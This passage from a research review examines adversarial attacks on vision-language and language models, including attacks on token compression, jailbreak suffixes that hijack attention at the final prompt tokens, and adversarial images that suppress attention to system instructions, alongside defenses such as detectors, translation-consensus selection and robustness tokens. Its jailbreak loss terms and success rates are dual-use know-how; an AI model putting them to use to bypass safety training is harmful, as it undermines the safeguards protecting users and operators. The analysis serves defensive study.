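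The experiment also differs from real deployment. After the compressor chooses its tokens, Yan and colleagues fill all 576 positions with copies of them before passing them to the language model, whereas a real compressor would pass on a shorter sequence. The setup still tests the loss of information. In a version adapted for Qwen3.5-9B, FATA left the full model with 99.3% of its accuracy, and compression then lost 46.4% of the answers that were still correct. However, that level of compression alone reduced accuracy on clean images from 89.6% to 65.1%.

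Yan and colleagues also built a detector that tracks a model's activations through the vision encoder, projector and language model. It checks for shifts along a direction learned from the attack that only lowers attention. With a threshold that flags 5% of harmless inputs, it caught 80.1% of images from that attack, 69.4% from CAGE, 53.3% from CAA and 49.7% from FATA. A detector that measures how far hidden states lie from normal ones caught only 13.4% of FATA images.

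The detector catches half of the FATA images, which makes it useful as a signal but not reliable enough to screen inputs. If one image in a thousand were an attack, about 99% of the alarms would be false. FATA also wasn't optimised to evade this detector, so an adaptive attack might well evade it more often.

### When compression makes a model safer

Dropping image tokens can also remove harmful content. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this on jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model give answers it should refuse. Most of their tests used images whose content carries the attack, without adversarial noise. They suspected that image tokens that fit poorly with the text interfere with the model's safety training.

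The method scores each image token by the highest attention it receives from any token in the second half of the text tokens, then removes the image tokens with low scores. It prunes in the middle layers rather than right at the start.

| | All tokens | FastV | Gu and colleagues' pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, refusals (%) | 19.0 | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| HADES, refusals (%) | 8.5 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
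| MM-SafetyBench, refusals (%) | 33.7 | 38.2 | 39.5 |
| HallusionBench, accuracy (%) | 59.7 | 53.5 | 60.5 |
| OCRBench, score | 861 | 799 | 753 |

*Results for Qwen2.5-VL, from Gu and colleagues. The first three rows are jailbreak tests, the fourth tests hallucination and the last tests reading.*

The average refusal rate on the three jailbreak tests rose from 20.4% to 33.7%. The share of harmless replies also rose, from 40.0% to 50.1%, so the model wasn't just apologising more often. Many jailbreaks still succeeded, and a safety prompt called AdaShield did much better on its own, with a 72.0% refusal rate on SafeBench. Combining it with the method raised that rate to 93.8%.

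The effect on hallucination is mixed. The share of Qwen2.5-VL's captions that mention an object not in the picture fell from 23.4% to 15.4%, but its accuracy on HallusionBench rose by less than one point, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell by about one point. Gu and colleagues chose the best pruning layer for each benchmark on separate validation data. With one fixed layer, refusals still reached 30.5% on SafeBench, but the gain on MM-SafetyBench shrank from about six points to two.

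The pruned model may resist some jailbreaks because it can no longer read harmful text in the image. The lower OCRBench score fits this explanation. But FastV also makes the model worse at reading, and it eliminated refusals on SafeBench, so poor reading can't fully explain the resistance.

These results don't contradict the attacks, because the attacker controls different things in each case. Compression can help when the harmful or distracting content sits in tokens that the compressor drops and the attacker hasn't manipulated the ranking. It can also weaken ordinary adversarial noise. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, FastV compression raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on MME under the ordinary attack from 20.5% to 32.7%. Compression does harm when the attacker can push the evidence below the cutoff.

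The timing of the pruning probably matters too. By the middle layers, the text tokens already contain general information about the image, so losing an image token does less harm. FastV prunes after layer 2 and VisionZip before layer 1, when the language model has done little or no processing of the tokens being removed. But Gu and colleagues' method also ranks tokens by attention, so an attacker could in principle attack that ranking too.

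### Stabilising the selection

Li and colleagues propose Translation-Consensus Selection, a defense that makes the ranking harder to manipulate. It creates three copies of the image, shifted by half a token's width to the right, down, or both. The encoder scores the tokens in the original and all three copies. The defense aligns the scores with the original grid, converts them to ranks and averages the ranks for each token. The compressor then keeps the tokens with the best average rank. The content of these tokens still comes from the unshifted image.

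The idea is that important parts of an image should stay important when the image shifts slightly, while adversarial noise often works only at one exact alignment. In support of this, when VisionZip kept 32 tokens, 88% of the replacement tokens that CIRA had pushed into the selection ranked high enough to be kept in only one of the four versions of the image.

With VisionZip on LLaVA-1.5, the defense reduced CIRA's compression-specific failure rate from 18.2% to 3.4% and changed average accuracy on clean images by at most half a point. Under CIRA, VisionZip selected between 0.3% and 12.3% of the tokens it had chosen on the clean image, depending on how many tokens it kept. With the defense, it selected between 63% and 71% of them. This comes close to the test missing from the CAA study, because the defense largely restores the clean ranking on images made with an optimised attack, and most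 of the failures disappear.

An adaptive attack removes much of the defense's benefit. Li and colleagues optimised the noise on all four versions of the image at once, with the same budget and number of steps. The failure rate under the defense rose to 12.7%, about three quarters of the 17.0% that the adaptive attack achieved without it. Between 6.5% and 35% of the original selection remained under this attack.

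Attackers can easily include the shifts in the attack because they are fixed and public. Choosing them at random for each image might help, although attackers can also optimise noise that still works under random shifts. The encoder must process four images instead of one, which uses some of the computation that compression saves. Li and colleagues tested the defense only with VisionZip on LLaVA-1.5, and it would need changes to work with FastV, which ranks tokens inside the language model.

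A developer can also look for these failures without stabilising the ranking. By definition, they disappear when the model uses all its tokens, so the developer could re-run a random sample of inputs without compression and see which answers change. Some changes would be ordinary compression errors, and this check would miss any attack that works with or without compression.

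## The last tokens before a language model replies

Attacks on compression work only on models that compress, but every chat model starts its reply from the last few tokens of the prompt, and an attacker can try to control what information reaches those tokens. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) provides the clearest causal evidence so far that an attack works through one narrow position. Its experiments used text-only models, but they are relevant to vision-language models because the language half of such a model is an ordinary language model. LLaVA-1.5, for instance, uses Vicuna, which began as a text-only chat model.

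### What the final tokens do

Chat software wraps the user's request in a template before passing it to the model, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The last few markers are the same for every request, so anything they hold about a particular request must have come from earlier tokens through attention. Since the reply starts from these markers, they are an aggregation point.

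*Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier findings that safety training changes a model's behaviour mostly in the first few words of its reply. Starting the reply of a model without safety training with a refusal is enough to make it behave like a safety-trained one. An attacker who controls the first few words may therefore need to control little else.

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied suffix attacks, which are jailbreaks that add optimised text after a harmful request. They tested 1,200 suffixes from GCG, a widely used attack of this type, on 741 harmful instructions. They ran most of the experiments on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and checked their findings on two other small models. Some suffixes worked on far more instructions than others.

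### Blocking the route and restoring it

The first experiment used attention knockout, which masks chosen tokens so that others can't attend to them. When Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped the final template tokens from attending to the suffix, the attack failed, even though the tokens of the reply could still attend to the suffix directly.

Knockout also shifts the blocked attention to other tokens, and this disturbance might itself have stopped the attack. The second experiment used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another. The researchers copied the attention outputs of the final template tokens from a run in which the attack had succeeded into one in which it had failed, and the attack then usually succeeded. General damage to the model would be unlikely to make a failed attack succeed, so the two experiments together are much more convincing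 than the knockout alone.

The route is narrow partly because the suffix comes after the request, so the attention mask prevents the suffix from changing the request's hidden states. The suffix can affect only the template tokens that follow it and the reply, and the experiments show that its effect on the template tokens is what matters.

When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced the last token's state, almost no answers about colours changed, but they replaced it at a layer where that token did not yet contain the image evidence. Deciding whether to refuse is also simpler than deciding which colour to name, and a few tokens may be enough to determine it earlier.

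### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how strongly the suffix controls the final tokens. The attention output at token i is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, so it can be split by source. Let S be the set of suffix tokens, and W_O^h the matrix that maps the output of head h back into the hidden state. The suffix's contribution is

$$y_{i\leftarrow S}=\sum_{h}\sum_{j\in S}\alpha^{h}_{ij}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{O}$$

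The dominance score measures how far this contribution points in the same direction as the whole attention output y_i. Scaled so that the scores of all parts of the prompt add up to one, it is

$$D_i(S)=\frac{y_{i\leftarrow S}\cdot y_i}{\|y_i\|^{2}}$$

Here is an invented example with vectors of only two dimensions.

| Part of the prompt | Share of attention | Contribution | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
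| Opening tokens | 70% | (0, 1) | 0.06 |
| Request | 10% | (1, −1) | 0.18 |
| Suffix | 20% | (3, 1) | 0.76 |

The contributions add up to (4, 1), whose squared length is 17. The suffix scores (3 × 4 + 1 × 1)/17, or 0.76. The suffix receives much less attention than the opening tokens but supplies about three quarters of the output, because the opening tokens act as a sink with small value vectors. A part can score above 1 if the other parts' contributions point in the opposite direction.

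By this measure, GCG suffixes dominate the final tokens to an unusual degree. But the score doesn't measure what the dominant content makes the model do, so a harmless instruction at the end of a prompt could also score highly.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that suffix tokens tend to become attention sinks and that their influence acts along the "refusal direction", a direction in the model's hidden states associated with refusing. The effect builds up over the layers and weakens the model's tendency to refuse. Amplifying this influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. The pattern held for several models and suffix attacks. The paper distinguishes these sinks from ordinary ones, which draw attention without passing much on.

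### Generality across requests and transfer across models

Suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to dominate the final tokens more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 in Gemma2 and 0.62 in Qwen2.5. Squaring these figures suggests that dominance accounts for only about 30% to 40% of the variation in how widely a suffix works. The two are probably linked because a dominant suffix leaves little room for the content of the request, so the particular request matters less.

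A correlation can't establish this, but Ben-Tov and colleagues also compared the original attack with a version that rewarded suffixes for dominating the final tokens. The modified attack produced suffixes that were up to five times more universal in some cases, with no extra computation.

"Universal" here means that one suffix works on many requests to the same model, not that it works on other models. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) measured how well attacks work on other models. They optimised adversarial text for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried it on five chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They counted a success if the text worked when placed either before or after the request.

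Suffixes made on Llama-2 succeeded on 73% of requests to Vicuna but only 5% of requests to Qwen2.5. Suffixes made on Vicuna succeeded on 97% of requests to Vicuna itself but on none to Llama-2, the model Vicuna was fine-tuned from. Transfer depends heavily on the target and isn't guaranteed even between closely related models.

An earlier attack, *AttnGCG* (2024), also drew the model's attention towards the suffix, which improved both direct attacks and transfer to some models. But the researchers called its transfer to GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models, then among the newest, unsatisfactory. Targeting attention has therefore helped suffixes work on more requests, but whether it helps them transfer to unfamiliar models is much less certain.

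### Adversarial text before the request

In most research on these attacks, the adversarial text comes at the end of the request. Eddoubi and colleagues also optimised text to go at the beginning.

| Target | Text before the request | Text after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 71 | 94 |
| Llama-2-7B | 35 | 40 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83 | 91 |

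*Successful attacks (%) with full access to the target, from Eddoubi and colleagues.*

Neither placing the adversarial text before the request nor placing it after is always better, but the attention patterns differed. When the adversarial text came after the request, it received more attention than the request in the later layers. When it came before, it received more attention only in the earlier layers. The request received most of the attention in most layers, even though the attack succeeded.

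An attack can therefore succeed without drawing most of the late-layer attention. This doesn't refute Ben-Tov and colleagues, because Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention weights from the target reply, not contributions to the final template tokens. One possible explanation is that text before the request changes the request's hidden states, which the causal mask allows, and the final tokens then pick up the altered content from the request. Blocking attention between the early text and the final tokens would leave this indirect route open.

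The same is true of images in models like LLaVA, where the image comes before the question and an adversarial image can affect the reply through the question's tokens. The final tokens must still receive that information, but cutting their direct link to the image is less likely to stop an attack than cutting their link to a suffix.

### Suppressing the hijack

Ben-Tov and colleagues used their finding to build a defense that needs no retraining. As the model processes the prompt, it weakens the most dominant contributions to the final template tokens and leaves the others unchanged. In their tests, the defense cut attack success from about 60% to between 9% and 24%. They mention reductions of up to tenfold, but the largest in their detailed results is about 6.4-fold.

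The researchers describe the loss of performance on ordinary tasks as minimal. Some loss is hard to avoid, because the final tokens gather legitimate information by the same route. A user who ends a long prompt with "answer in one sentence" wants that instruction to strongly affect the reply. Prompts that end with important instructions would therefore be a stricter test of how much performance the defense loses than general benchmarks are.

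They didn't test an adaptive attack. An attacker who knows about the defense could try to spread the suffix's influence so that no contribution stands out, or could rely on text before the request. Suppression works against existing suffixes, which is useful evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence that the defense is secure. A defender could also just detect the shift without suppressing any contributions, as some prompt-injection detectors do.

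### Evidence from larger models

Gemma2-2B is small by current standards, and refusal could work differently in larger models. *Attention Slipping* (2025) examined GCG attacks on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that attention to the harmful request fell during the attack in all four. On Gemma2-9B, the median of the attention measure dropped from about 0.8 to 0.3.

We would expect this if the suffix displaced the request. But the result is only a correlation, and the measurement covers all layers and heads, so it doesn't isolate the final tokens.

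The largest model with related evidence is Llama-3-70B. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) separately measured how harmful words and the jailbreak text around them affected two groups of the model's attention heads involved in safety. The harmful words alone had a median effect near zero on both groups. The jailbreak text strongly suppressed one group, with a median contribution of about −4, while the other stayed positive at about +2. Models with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

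The jailbreak therefore suppresses only part of the model's safety signal, and a defender might be able to read what remains. The result is consistent with attacker-controlled text interfering with how attention heads pass on information about harm. It doesn't show that the interference goes through the final template tokens. Showing that would require repeating the knockout and patching experiments on a model of this size.

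### Images that outweigh the question

The nearest multimodal equivalent to a universal suffix is an adversarial image that forces the same reply to any question. *Attention Hijacking*, mentioned earlier for its effect on hallucination, tries to create such an image. The paper first studies ordinary attacks that optimise an image for one question. When such an image also worked with a new question, the reply tokens attended mostly to the image in certain attention heads, but this pattern broke down when the attack failed.

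They therefore added a loss that rewards the pattern directly. Let Ā_img be the average attention that a token of the reply gives to each image token, and Ā_txt the average it gives to each text token. For every selected head and every token of the chosen reply, the attacker adds

$$\max\!\left(0,\;r-\frac{\bar A_{\text{img}}}{\bar A_{\text{txt}}}\right)^{2}$$

This term falls to zero once the ratio reaches the threshold r. The attacker minimises the sum together with the usual loss on the chosen reply.

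| | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL-2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | DeepSeek-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, original question | 69.2 | 92.8 | 26.8 | 96.4 |
| Ordinary attack, unrelated question | 23.8 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 29.6 |
| Attention Hijacking, original question | 98.0 | 97.8 | 88.0 | 98.0 |
| Attention Hijacking, unrelated question | 67.4 | 95.7 | 66.2 | 64.5 |

*Replies that exactly match the attacker's text (%), at 16/255, from* Attention Hijacking. *The ordinary attack is projected gradient descent.*

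An ablation on InternVL-2.5 shows that most of the gain comes from the attention loss. Removing it cut the attack's success rate on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%, although the attack still worked every time on the original question. Even with a quarter of the perturbation budget (4/255), the full attack succeeded on 73.6% of unrelated questions. This is among the best evidence that an attention objective can achieve more with a smaller change to the image, but the ablation covers only one model and one target reply.

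The attack, however, strengthens the link between the reply and the image as a whole rather than targeting a narrow position. A variant that pushed the reply to attend evenly to all the image tokens succeeded on only 20.0% of unrelated questions. The successful version may concentrate attention on a few image tokens, but the researchers didn't check whether particular tokens were responsible.

The most effective layers also differ from those in the suffix results. When the researchers applied the loss to one layer at a time, early and middle layers usually gave better results on new questions than late ones. This is consistent with the image starting to control the model's behavior before the reply is determined at the final tokens.

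The images, like the suffixes, worked on many questions but not on many models. Images made on InternVL-2.5 transferred poorly to the other three models, as did images from the baseline attacks.

### Images that draw attention from the system instructions

Li and colleagues' image-based jailbreak targets the start of the prompt rather than the end. It raises the reply's attention to the image and lowers its attention to the tokens before the image, which include any system instructions and the markers that show who is speaking.

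On LLaVA-1.5, an attack that targeted only the output succeeded on an average of 60.4% of harmful requests. Adding both attention terms raised this to 80.9%. Adding only the term that lowers attention to the early tokens gave 69.6%, and adding only the term that raises attention to the image gave 61.0%. But in a separate set of runs, a stronger version of the image term reached 81.2% alone, which makes it doubtful that the attack has to suppress the early tokens explicitly. The measurements also fluctuate, with success at 72.9% for a budget of 16/255 and 64.9% for the larger budget of 20/255.

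To test whether the loss of attention causes the jailbreak, Li and colleagues restored that attention without changing the adversarial image. They added a constant b to the early tokens' attention scores before softmax, which multiplies their weights relative to those of the other tokens by e^b. The jailbreak's success rate on 50 requests to Qwen-VL changed as follows.

| Constant b | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
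|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (%) | 88 | 76 | 84 | 26 |

*From Li and colleagues.*

The rise from 76% to 84% amounts to only four requests and may be chance, but the drop to 26% is too large to be chance. Setting b = 2 makes the relative weight of the early tokens more than seven times as high. Li and colleagues took the result as proof that the attack needs the loss of attention. But this setting also shortened the model's replies, so some attacks may have failed because the model no longer wrote full answers. Running the same intervention on harmless requests would show how much of the drop comes from restored safety and how much from damaged output.

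The paper calls the effect "safety blindness", meaning that the model fails to retrieve its safety instructions. That term is too strong for two of the main models. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL rely mostly on formatting markers instead of written safety instructions, so the attack may weaken habits that safety training has attached to those markers. (Tokens near the start of a prompt are a weak point in training too: Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, found that planted triggers work best at these sink positions.)

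The evidence on transfer is inconsistent. The main text reports success rates of 52.0% on GPT-4o, 39.6% on Claude 3.5 and 54.8% on Gemini 1.5, but the detailed results give averages of 17.0%, 29.6% and 34.8%. Even these lower figures exceed the ordinary attack's success rates of 5.9% to 11.6%. The images are fragile, though, since mild JPEG compression cut success on Qwen-VL from 92% to 6%.

Neither image study repeated the central experiment of Ben-Tov and colleagues by blocking the final template tokens from attending to the image. An informative version would also have to block the route through the question's tokens, because the model might otherwise use that route instead, as happened in the experiments by Salazar and colleagues. Patching the final tokens from a successful image jailbreak into a failed one would be simpler, and would show whether images and suffixes affect the decision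 to refuse through the same position.

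## Massive activations, registers and added tokens as protection

Attacks on the final prompt tokens change what those tokens receive through attention. An attacker might instead interfere with massive activations, the few enormous hidden values found at many attention sinks. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) suspect in *Robustness Tokens* that adversarial attacks exploit these values. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that they protect a model from small input changes. Both could be right, since an attack might succeed by removing that protection. But there is little evidence for either claim, and none of it comes from vision-language models.

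### How a large value could keep a model stable

Fahradyan and colleagues base their argument on ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. For each neuron, the hidden states that give a total input of exactly zero form a boundary. A change that crosses no boundary leaves the network acting as the same linear function, while crossing one switches a neuron on or off. With x for the hidden state, w_i for the weights of neuron i and b_i for its bias, the distance to the boundary is

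$$\text{dist}(x,H_i)=\frac{|w_i^{\top}x+b_i|}{\|w_i\|}$$

One very large value in x can make this distance large. Take an invented neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −5.

| Hidden state | Neuron's total input | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: (1, 1) | 2 | 0.4 |
| With a massive activation: (20, 1) | 59 | 11.8 |
| Massive activation set to zero: (0, 1) | −1 | 0.2 |
| Other value set to zero: (20, 0) | 55 | 11.0 |

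A change of length 0.5 can switch the neuron off in the ordinary state, but not in the state with the massive activation. Setting the massive activation to zero moves the hidden state just across the boundary, so the neuron's output changes before any attack.

The protection depends on the weights. A neuron with weights (0, 5) and bias −4 ignores the first value, so its boundary stays 0.2 away from (20, 1) however large that value becomes. Fahradyan and colleagues therefore need two conditions to prove that a large enough value x_k keeps the hidden state a chosen distance from every boundary in a layer. With x_−k for the rest of the hidden state and η for a number between 0 and 1, the conditions are

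$$\|x_{-k}\|<\eta\,|x_k|\qquad\text{and}\qquad |w_{ik}|>\eta\,\|w_{i,-k}\|\ \text{ for every neuron } i$$

In a layer with 768 dimensions, a typical weight is about 1/28 of the norm of its neuron's weight vector. For the guarantee to hold, the massive activation would have to be about 28 times the norm of the rest of the hidden state. Some massive activations may be that large, but a single neuron with a much smaller weight on x_k breaks the guarantee. A small change can also grow from layer to layer, so a guarantee for the whole network requires a far larger activation.

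Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that the proof leaves out attention and normalisation. In a transformer, normalisation rescales each hidden state before the neurons process it, which cancels much of the extra distance. But it might preserve the protection in another way, because when one value makes up most of a vector's length, rescaling shrinks all the other values, including any change the attacker has made to them.

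Crossing a neuron's boundary is also different from changing the model's answer. A purely linear classifier has no such boundaries, yet many small pixel changes can add up and change its answer. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether massive activations make a model more robust.

### What happens when massive activations are removed

Fahradyan and colleagues tracked several image classifiers and language models during training. As massive activations grew, fewer neuron boundaries lay near the data and accuracy under attack rose, often long after ordinary test accuracy had levelled off. But many other things change during training, so this doesn't show that the massive activations caused the robustness.

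The paper's suppression test is more informative. It sets the largest values to zero and counts how many predictions stay the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

| Model | Values set to zero | Accuracy without attack | Predictions unchanged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.9 | 39.8 |
| ViT Tiny | Top 4 | 59.4 | 21.9 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.7 | 38.8 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.5 | 59.4 |
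| Small GPT | Top 4 | 26.0 | 2.0 |
| Small GPT | Random 4 | 63.7 | 57.3 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2 | 6.6 |
| Pythia 160M | Top 6 | 21.1 | 1.0 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.6 | 6.1 |

*Percentages, from Fahradyan and colleagues.*

The number of nearby boundaries also rose, from 48 to 62 in ViT Tiny and from 12 to 43 in the small GPT, as expected from the geometric argument.

The main problem is that accuracy without an attack also fell. Counting unchanged predictions instead of correct ones helps, because a model isn't penalized for answers that were already wrong. But a damaged model may also separate its possible answers less clearly, which would make its predictions easier to flip. The number of unchanged predictions did fall by a larger proportion than accuracy (45% against 17% for ViT Tiny), but it's hard to say how much of that drop is ordinary damage to the model.

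Zeroing random values is a weak control for this, because those values are small and removing them barely affects the model. A better control would be to damage the model in another way until its accuracy falls by the same amount, and then compare the number of unchanged predictions.

The large values may also contain information about the image's class. In a simple network trained on handwritten digits, Fahradyan and colleagues found a different pattern of large activations for each class. Massive activations in language models, by contrast, are typically almost the same for every input. If the large values in ViT Tiny also depend on the class, zeroing them removes some of the information that the model uses to identify it.

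The models are also small. ViT Tiny classified CIFAR-10 images, which are tiny pictures in ten categories, and the GPT model trained on Shakespeare's text. In the training experiments, the attacks on vision transformers changed each pixel value by at most 0.0025, less than 1/255. The attacks on language models changed the token vectors directly, which someone typing a prompt can't do.

The location of the massive activations also makes these results harder to apply to vision-language models. Fahradyan and colleagues examined a ViT Small whose massive activations were on the class token. They suggest that this is enough to protect the model because neurons process each token separately and the classifier reads only the class token. In DINOv2 and CLIP, the outliers are mostly on a few background image tokens. By the same reasoning, they would leave hundreds of other image tokens, which LLaVA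 relies on, without direct protection. Fahradyan and colleagues also note that Llama 2 doesn't have massive activations on every token. The Vicuna model in LLaVA-1.5 is based on Llama 2.

### Ten secret tokens

Pulfer and colleagues try to protect a vision transformer by adding ten learned tokens to its input, without changing the model's weights. Let f be the original encoder, r the added tokens, x a clean image, and x_adv an adversarial version of it made on the encoder without r. They choose r to maximise

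$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\cos\big(f([r,x]),f(x)\big)+\cos\big(f([r,x_{\text{adv}}]),f(x)\big)\Big]$$

One part keeps the output for clean images close to the original. The other moves the output for attacked images towards the encoder's original output for the clean ones. The method resembles FARE, which fine-tunes the encoder, but it trains ten vectors instead of the whole encoder. It covers the image tokens as well as the class token, so it could suit models such as LLaVA. Training took fewer than 200 steps, with eight images each.

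| DINOv2 size | Feature similarity under attack | Classification under attack | Segmentation under attack | Classification without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.09 → 0.93 | 0.0 → 31.9 | 2.8 → 24.6 | 80.0 → 78.5 |
| Base | 0.05 → 0.92 | 0.0 → 50.0 | 3.1 → 23.4 | 83.4 → 83.1 |
| Large | 0.06 → 0.89 | 0.3 → 62.9 | 4.5 → 21.2 | 85.5 → 84.2 |
| Giant | 0.12 → 0.89 | 0.3 → 63.1 | 4.7 → 23.3 | 85.2 → 85.6 |

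*Scores without → with Robustness Tokens, from Pulfer and colleagues. Similarity is the cosine between clean and attacked features. Segmentation means outlining the objects in an image.*

The tokens make the models much more robust and only slightly reduce performance on clean images. They also protect against attacks other than the kind used in training, which disturbed the features without regard to any task. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, the tokens raised classification accuracy from at most 1.9% to between 24% and 60%. But the models still perform far worse under attack than on clean images, especially in segmentation, where they keep only about 50% to 60% of their clean score.

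Pulfer and colleagues measured only feature similarity for two other model families. It rose from between −0.02 and 0.13 to between 0.86 and 0.91 on three sizes of OpenCLIP, and from 0.16 to 0.74 on the base version of DeiT-III. High similarity doesn't guarantee correct answers, so it's hard to tell from these results how well the tokens would protect a model that uses OpenCLIP.

### Do attacks work through massive activations?

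Pulfer and colleagues examined massive activations by recording the largest value in each layer for one clean image and its adversarial version. In DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the attack made the massive activations much smaller. In DeiT-III, it made them slightly larger, mostly in the last few layers. With Robustness Tokens, the values returned to about normal in DINOv2 but seemed to rise above normal in OpenCLIP.

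The drop in massive activations in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP is consistent with the idea that these activations protect a model and that attacks succeed by suppressing them. But one image per model can't establish a pattern. An attack that turns the features almost at right angles to their original direction will also change many other internal values, and some of these changes may not contribute to its success. The DeiT-III result suggests that an attack can succeed without reducing massive activations at all.

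It is also doubtful that the tokens work mainly by restoring these values. Pulfer and colleagues found that the tokens help smaller models too, in which they say massive activations don't appear. Larger models did benefit more in classification, which they saw as a sign that massive activations were involved, but there was no such trend in segmentation or feature similarity. In OpenCLIP, the features recovered even though the massive activations did not return to normal. (One possible reason the excess did no harm is that once a sink takes nearly all the attention, a higher score changes very little.)

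A better test would be to run the model on an adversarial image while holding its massive activations at their values from the clean image. Lovisotto and colleagues did something similar when they restored a single key in the DETR detector. If the features recovered, the attack must have worked through the massive activations. Holding the values in place also shouldn't reduce accuracy on clean images, which is the main problem with the suppression test. Repeating the test with an adaptive attack would show whether the intervention could serve as a defense.

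### What remains if the attacker knows the tokens

Pulfer and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but the attacker knew only the original encoder and not the added tokens. Against the protected model, these are therefore transfer attacks from a closely related model. The attack images were made for the unprotected DINOv2, so part of the protected model's gain may come from this difference in access. That part could be large, since Mei and colleagues found that images made on ordinary CLIP hardly affected LLaVA models with a hardened version of CLIP.

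Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train similar tokens, because the training is quick. They suggest that a defender could vary the number of tokens and the layers that receive them. No published test seems to cover an attacker who knows the exact tokens.

The closest evidence comes from Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*. They combined adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with prompt tuning, which adapts a frozen model to a new task by adding learned tokens, and then attacked the model in several ways.

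| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 93.2 |
| Ten steps, ignoring the added tokens | 87.6 |
| One step, ignoring the added tokens | 78.9 |
| Ten steps, taking the added tokens into account | 1.2 |

*From Eskandar and colleagues.*

The defense looked strong only because the attacker optimised the noise against the model without the tokens. One sign of this is that the ten-step attack did less damage than the one-step attack. Extra steps normally make an attack stronger, but here they probably fitted the noise more closely to that model.

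Robustness Tokens have the same weakness that led to this result, because they are also trained on adversarial images made without the tokens. Their training objective is different, so they may not fail as completely, but there is little reason to expect most of their reported robustness to survive an adaptive attack.

Keeping the tokens secret might not be enough, because an attacker who can send enough queries may find an image that fools the model without learning them. Eskandar and colleagues tested a similar defense, with tokens in every layer and a retrained input layer, against an attack that sees only the model's predicted labels. Accuracy fell to 5.1% under this attack, compared with 66.6% under a transfer attack made on ordinary models. A defender could limit queries, but that would be a separate protection.

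Training against attacks that take the tokens into account works better. In the same setup, Eskandar and colleagues' method, ADAPT, raised accuracy under the ten-step adaptive attack from 3.0% to 38.3%. However, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.8% to 79.1%, and AutoAttack still reduced ADAPT's accuracy to 19.9%. Adversarial training of the whole model achieved 53.4% under the ten-step attack and 34.8% under AutoAttack.

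When ADAPT added tokens only at the input and left the input layer unchanged, accuracy was 44.7% on clean images and 15.2% under attack. Robustness Tokens are also added only at the input, so making them withstand an informed attacker could reduce accuracy much more than the published results suggest.

Secret tokens could still be useful if they worked like passwords. They take little compute to train, so each company could use its own set and replace it regularly. This would help only if noise made for one set failed against another. An attacker could train several sets and look for noise that works on all of them, but it isn't clear how well this would work.

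Attackers can already use added tokens to make adversarial images that transfer better between models. In *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added learned tokens to a substitute model to make it more robust, then made adversarial images on it. With 400 tokens shared by all images, the attack's average success rate on eight classifiers, including the substitute itself, rose from 54.1% to 69.8%. This resembles Mei and colleagues' finding that adversarial images made on hardened encoders transfer better.

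The attack's success rate fell to 21.9% with only 10 shared tokens, but training 10 tokens separately for each image raised it to 58.5%. None of the targets had secret tokens, so these results don't show that the attack would defeat Robustness Tokens.

### Registers under attack

Registers hold the outlier values outside the image. The method in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, which needs no retraining, starts from the neurons that create the outliers. In one version of OpenCLIP, these are fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer. The method appends a blank token, copies each neuron's highest activation to it, and sets that neuron's activation to zero on all other tokens. The image tokens then have no outliers, and the model's ImageNet accuracy stays at 71.3%. Setting the same activations to zero without moving them to a new token lowers accuracy by about 20%.

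The model therefore seems to need the outliers, but not on the image tokens. The same method removed them from the encoder of a LLaVA model without changing its average score of 46.2 on eight benchmarks. Moving the outliers instead of deleting them would also allow a clearer test of their role in robustness, since researchers could run the same attack before and after a move that barely reduces clean accuracy.

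Pulfer and colleagues compared DINOv2 models trained with and without registers. Under a white-box attack, classification accuracy was at most 0.9% with registers and 0.3% without. Segmentation scores were also similar, and feature similarity was slightly lower with registers at all four model sizes. Registers don't stop a strong attack. A weaker attack might reveal a difference, because both versions fail almost completely at this strength.

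Registers didn't consistently change the benefit of Robustness Tokens. Adding registers to a model with Robustness Tokens raised accuracy on attacked images from 63.1% to 69.9% for the giant model but lowered it from 62.9% to 58.7% for the large model.

Some claims that registers improve robustness are about unusual images rather than adversarial attacks. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) combined the class token with the average of the registers, which improved accuracy on sketches and on ImageNet-Adversarial. Despite its name, that dataset contains unaltered photographs that are difficult to classify. Better accuracy on sketches and difficult photographs doesn't show that a model can resist optimized noise, though Su and colleagues list register embeddings as a defense against adversarial perturbations.

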